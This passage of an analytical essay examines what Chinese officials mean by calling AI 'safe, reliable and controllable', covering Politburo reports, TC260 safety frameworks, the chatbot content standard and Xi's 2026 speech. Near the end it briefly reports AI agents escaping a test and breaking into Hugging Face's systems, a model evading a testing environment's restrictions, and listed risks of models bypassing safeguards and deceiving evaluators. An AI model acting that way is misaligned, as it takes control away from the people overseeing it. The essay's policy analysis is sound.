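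The passage on risk is harder to interpret. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI point out that Chinese leaders had never before called the risks of AI "unprecedented", and that a whole paragraph on safety is unusual in a report of this kind. But Xi didn't name any technology or say what could go wrong. Wagner and Zhou think it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the Politburo discussed the dangers of the most advanced systems. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since 2018. The report mentions neither large language models nor general AI, and the invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, worked on computer vision and pattern recognition. So the session is good evidence against the supplier reading of the formula, but it doesn't show whether the formula means control by people in general or control by the state.

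China's State Council also treated the subjects separately in its "AI Plus" policy that August. The passage on chips and computing power contains neither phrase, and the three-part formula appears in a passage on working with other countries to manage the risks of AI applications. The policy also names black-box models, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic discrimination as risks, which are much more technical than the four social problems listed in 2017.

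### What a chatbot has to pass

A standard for generative AI that took effect on 1 November 2025 is far more specific than any of the passages on human control. The Cyberspace Administration released it in March 2025, and according to China Media Project it lists 31 "main safety and security risks". Breaches of "core socialist values", the Party's official code, are at the top of the list and include content that undermines national unity or social stability. Some of the other risks also appear in foreign standards.

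Developers must filter their training data and test their models' output. The tests require a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated at least monthly, that covers every type of content and every language the service supports. A company can't legally launch a model in China without filing it with the regulator and meeting the regulator's standards, so the question bank requirement is binding, unlike the *Ethical Norms* and the frameworks.

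Alex Colville's China Media Project analysis also examines sample questions that one of the standard's main drafting bodies helped create. Some test whether a model classifies advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible forms of terrorism and extremism. The questions supplement the standard, so they show how one of its drafters understood the rules but do not bind other companies.

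Colville then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and described the government's efforts for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some Uyghur programmes, along with government-sponsored ones. Colville reached the DeepSeek model through an outside service, so the restriction probably came from the model's training rather than a filter on DeepSeek's website. One question is a very small test, but the answers are what one would expect from the standard.

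This is strong evidence of what regulators want *anquan* to cover, but weaker evidence about *kekong*, because a model could answer every question on national unity acceptably and still fail to shut down when instructed.

### The dispute over convergence

Since 2024, several researchers have argued that Chinese and foreign ideas of AI safety are moving closer. Their evidence includes commitments endorsed in December 2024 by 17 Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei. The commitments came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which had drafted the pledge with the human-takeover clause in 2019.

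According to Concordia AI, the companies promised to fund dedicated safety teams, research the safety of advanced AI, and carry out red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, then asked them for details of what they had done and referred to OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies on dangerous capabilities. Scott Singer saw a "strong similarity" between Chinese and international thinking on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risks.

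Colville replied that ten of the 17 companies had also contributed to the content standard. The standard had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so these companies already knew what regulators would count as safe when they made their promises. He is right that a foreign reader can't take "red teaming" in the commitments to mean only tests for dangerous capabilities, but this doesn't show that the companies meant only political tests. A safety team can test a model's answers about both Taiwan and nerve agents, and CAICT's choice of American examples suggests that it wanted some tests for dangerous capabilities.

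The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Sheehan and Singer themselves write that control over politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far and is unlikely to lose its priority. Colville supports dialogue on catastrophic risks. They disagree mainly about how much weight to give non-binding documents.

Sheehan and Singer expect such documents to become rules fairly quickly. TC260 released a draft plan for standards four months after its first framework, and ten days after the second it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. They also think Framework 2.0 was written mainly for domestic readers, despite its official English translation. TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event in the week before the UN General Assembly, where China presented a different initiative. These are reasonable arguments for taking the framework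 seriously, but a standard for grading risks could still include little about runaway AI.

Concordia AI adds evidence from emergency planning. The government's revised emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI safety among the things to monitor, along with animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later, a Politburo session treated AI as a matter of public security, like food safety and disaster prevention. Senior officials were clearly paying attention, though an AI emergency, as they understood it, could be either a flood of fake videos or a system that nobody can stop.

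The slogan by itself is weak evidence of concern about loss of control, as one of Concordia AI's own examples shows. In December 2024, the head of the office at a national security research centre with close ties to the security authorities published an essay on AI. It discussed catastrophic misuse, social disruption and the risk of China falling behind, and repeated that AI must be "safe, reliable, and controllable", but it did not explicitly address loss of control. In its next newsletter, Concordia AI still treated an official's use of the same three adjectives as a sign of that concern.

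Sheehan and Singer describe the fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control", which suggests why Party officials might care about both kinds of control. Censors can't control the output of a model that doesn't follow its operators' instructions. Officials therefore have a reason to worry about runaway AI even if they don't share foreign researchers' values.

### Xi's explanation in 2026

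Xi connected the slogan with human control most directly at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he made four proposals to other countries. The second was to strengthen awareness of risk and ensure that AI is *anquan kekong* ("secure and controllable" in the official English). He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and ensure that AI is "always under human control". Near the end of the Chinese text, he added that measures to guard against loss of control had to keep up with the technology.

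The Chinese clause about human control has exactly the same wording as the one in the 2021 *Ethical Norms*. The president was now using an advisory committee's explanation of "controllable", perhaps by way of other documents.

Xi was speaking to a foreign audience and had diplomatic reasons to use language that other governments would welcome. In the same proposal, he objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security in AI. When he turned to China's own policies, he used the three-part formula with laws, norms and ethics, and did not mention human control. The official English version of that passage has "safe, secure and controllable", which drops "reliable" and seems to translate *anquan* as both "safe" and "secure".

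Xi also compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, had said at Davos in January 2025 that a driver can't accelerate with confidence if the brakes aren't under control. Both men presented control partly as a way to go faster, as the State Council had in 2017.

Officials soon reused Xi's wording. TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) gives its guiding principle in the same words as the opening of Xi's second proposal. Zheng's commentary in the business outlet Yicai, *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (2026), lists some of the framework's risks, including models that take resources without permission, bypass safeguards, deceive evaluators or break out of isolation. These risks are specific enough to test for. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that the framework also covers the supply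 chain. An official from one of the bodies that worked on it told the state broadcaster that China needed better tests for back doors in open-source components. "Safe and controllable" therefore introduces a document that covers both models escaping human control and components that can't be trusted.

The regulator had already applied some of these ideas to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In joint guidelines issued in May 2026, it told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, according to The Straits Times. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and give users the final decision over what an agent does on its own. When an agent is about to send money to a stranger, that power is more useful to the user than a general right to halt AI.

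The state security minister, Chen Yixin, had different priorities. In an article published the day before Framework 3.0, he set out six risks of AI:

1. Hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to threaten the political system and its ideology.
2. AI could make cyberattacks cheaper and more powerful.
3. Foreign spies could collect secrets with AI, and Chinese users could leak them to foreign products.
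4. Countries with a lead in AI could use export controls and closed systems to hold others back.
5. AI could disrupt social governance, for example through biased algorithms and unclear responsibility.
6. AI could transform warfare.

None of Chen's six headings is about people losing control of AI. His first and fourth risks correspond to the state-control and supplier readings of "controllable", and his fifth resembles the social worries in the 2017 Plan. The list shows that concern about losing control of AI hadn't replaced the older concerns. It isn't a summary of the government's view, though, since a minister for state security would naturally begin with spies and subversion.

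On 9 October, the Party's Central Committee and China's State Council repeated the three-part formula in a joint policy on "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for technology-led growth. The table compares the formula's main appearances since 2025.

| Date | Where it appears | What has to be safe, reliable and controllable | What the passage asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Politburo session | AI | Laws, ethical rules, monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
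| August 2025 | "AI Plus" policy | The development of AI | Joint work with other countries on the risks of applications |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech, on China's own policies | AI | Laws, policies, norms and ethical rules |
| October 2026 | Joint Party and State Council policy | AI | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response |

None of the four passages defines "controllable" or mentions human control. Two call for monitoring and early warning, which the State Council also wanted in 2017. It is still unclear what the monitors should watch for. The rest of the October passage is about putting AI into cars, phones, robots and traditional industries.

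### How far back the evidence reaches

The *Ethical Norms* are the most useful later evidence about the Governance Principles, because the same committee wrote them only two years later to develop the Principles. They make it fairly likely that at least some members already had human control in mind when they called for "controllability" in June 2019. Zeng Yi's 2018 keywords, which put "human control" under safety, also support this reading. However, the committee could have settled on this meaning after it published the Principles.

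Later policy is a much weaker guide to the 2017 Plan. The science ministry led the work on the plan, when the internet regulator was marginal to AI policy. The internet regulator later directed both the content standard and the safety frameworks. The 2,000 test questions are therefore evidence of what that regulator wants from chatbots, but not of what science ministry officials meant by controllable development years before China had chatbots like these to regulate.

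Although both speeches are Xi's, his explanation from 2026 may not show what he meant by the sentence in 2018, because AI changed a great deal in between. In 2018, an AI that evaded its testers was still mostly hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In August, researchers reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had got round the restrictions of a British testing environment. The officials who worked on Framework 3.0 could draw on such incidents.

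Both the committee in 2021 and Xi in 2026 added a clause about AI remaining under human control, which would have been unnecessary if "controllable" had plainly meant that already. They may have added it for emphasis, but the simpler explanation is that the slogan was ambiguous.

Later usage mostly confirms a distinction already visible in 2018 between "safe and controllable" and independence from foreign technology. Tan Tieniu used a separate phrase for that independence in 2018, and Xi did the same in 2025. But the national standard of 2018 defined "safe and controllable" through a user's rights against a supplier, so an official who applied the phrase to AI that year could easily have been thinking of chips and back doors as well.
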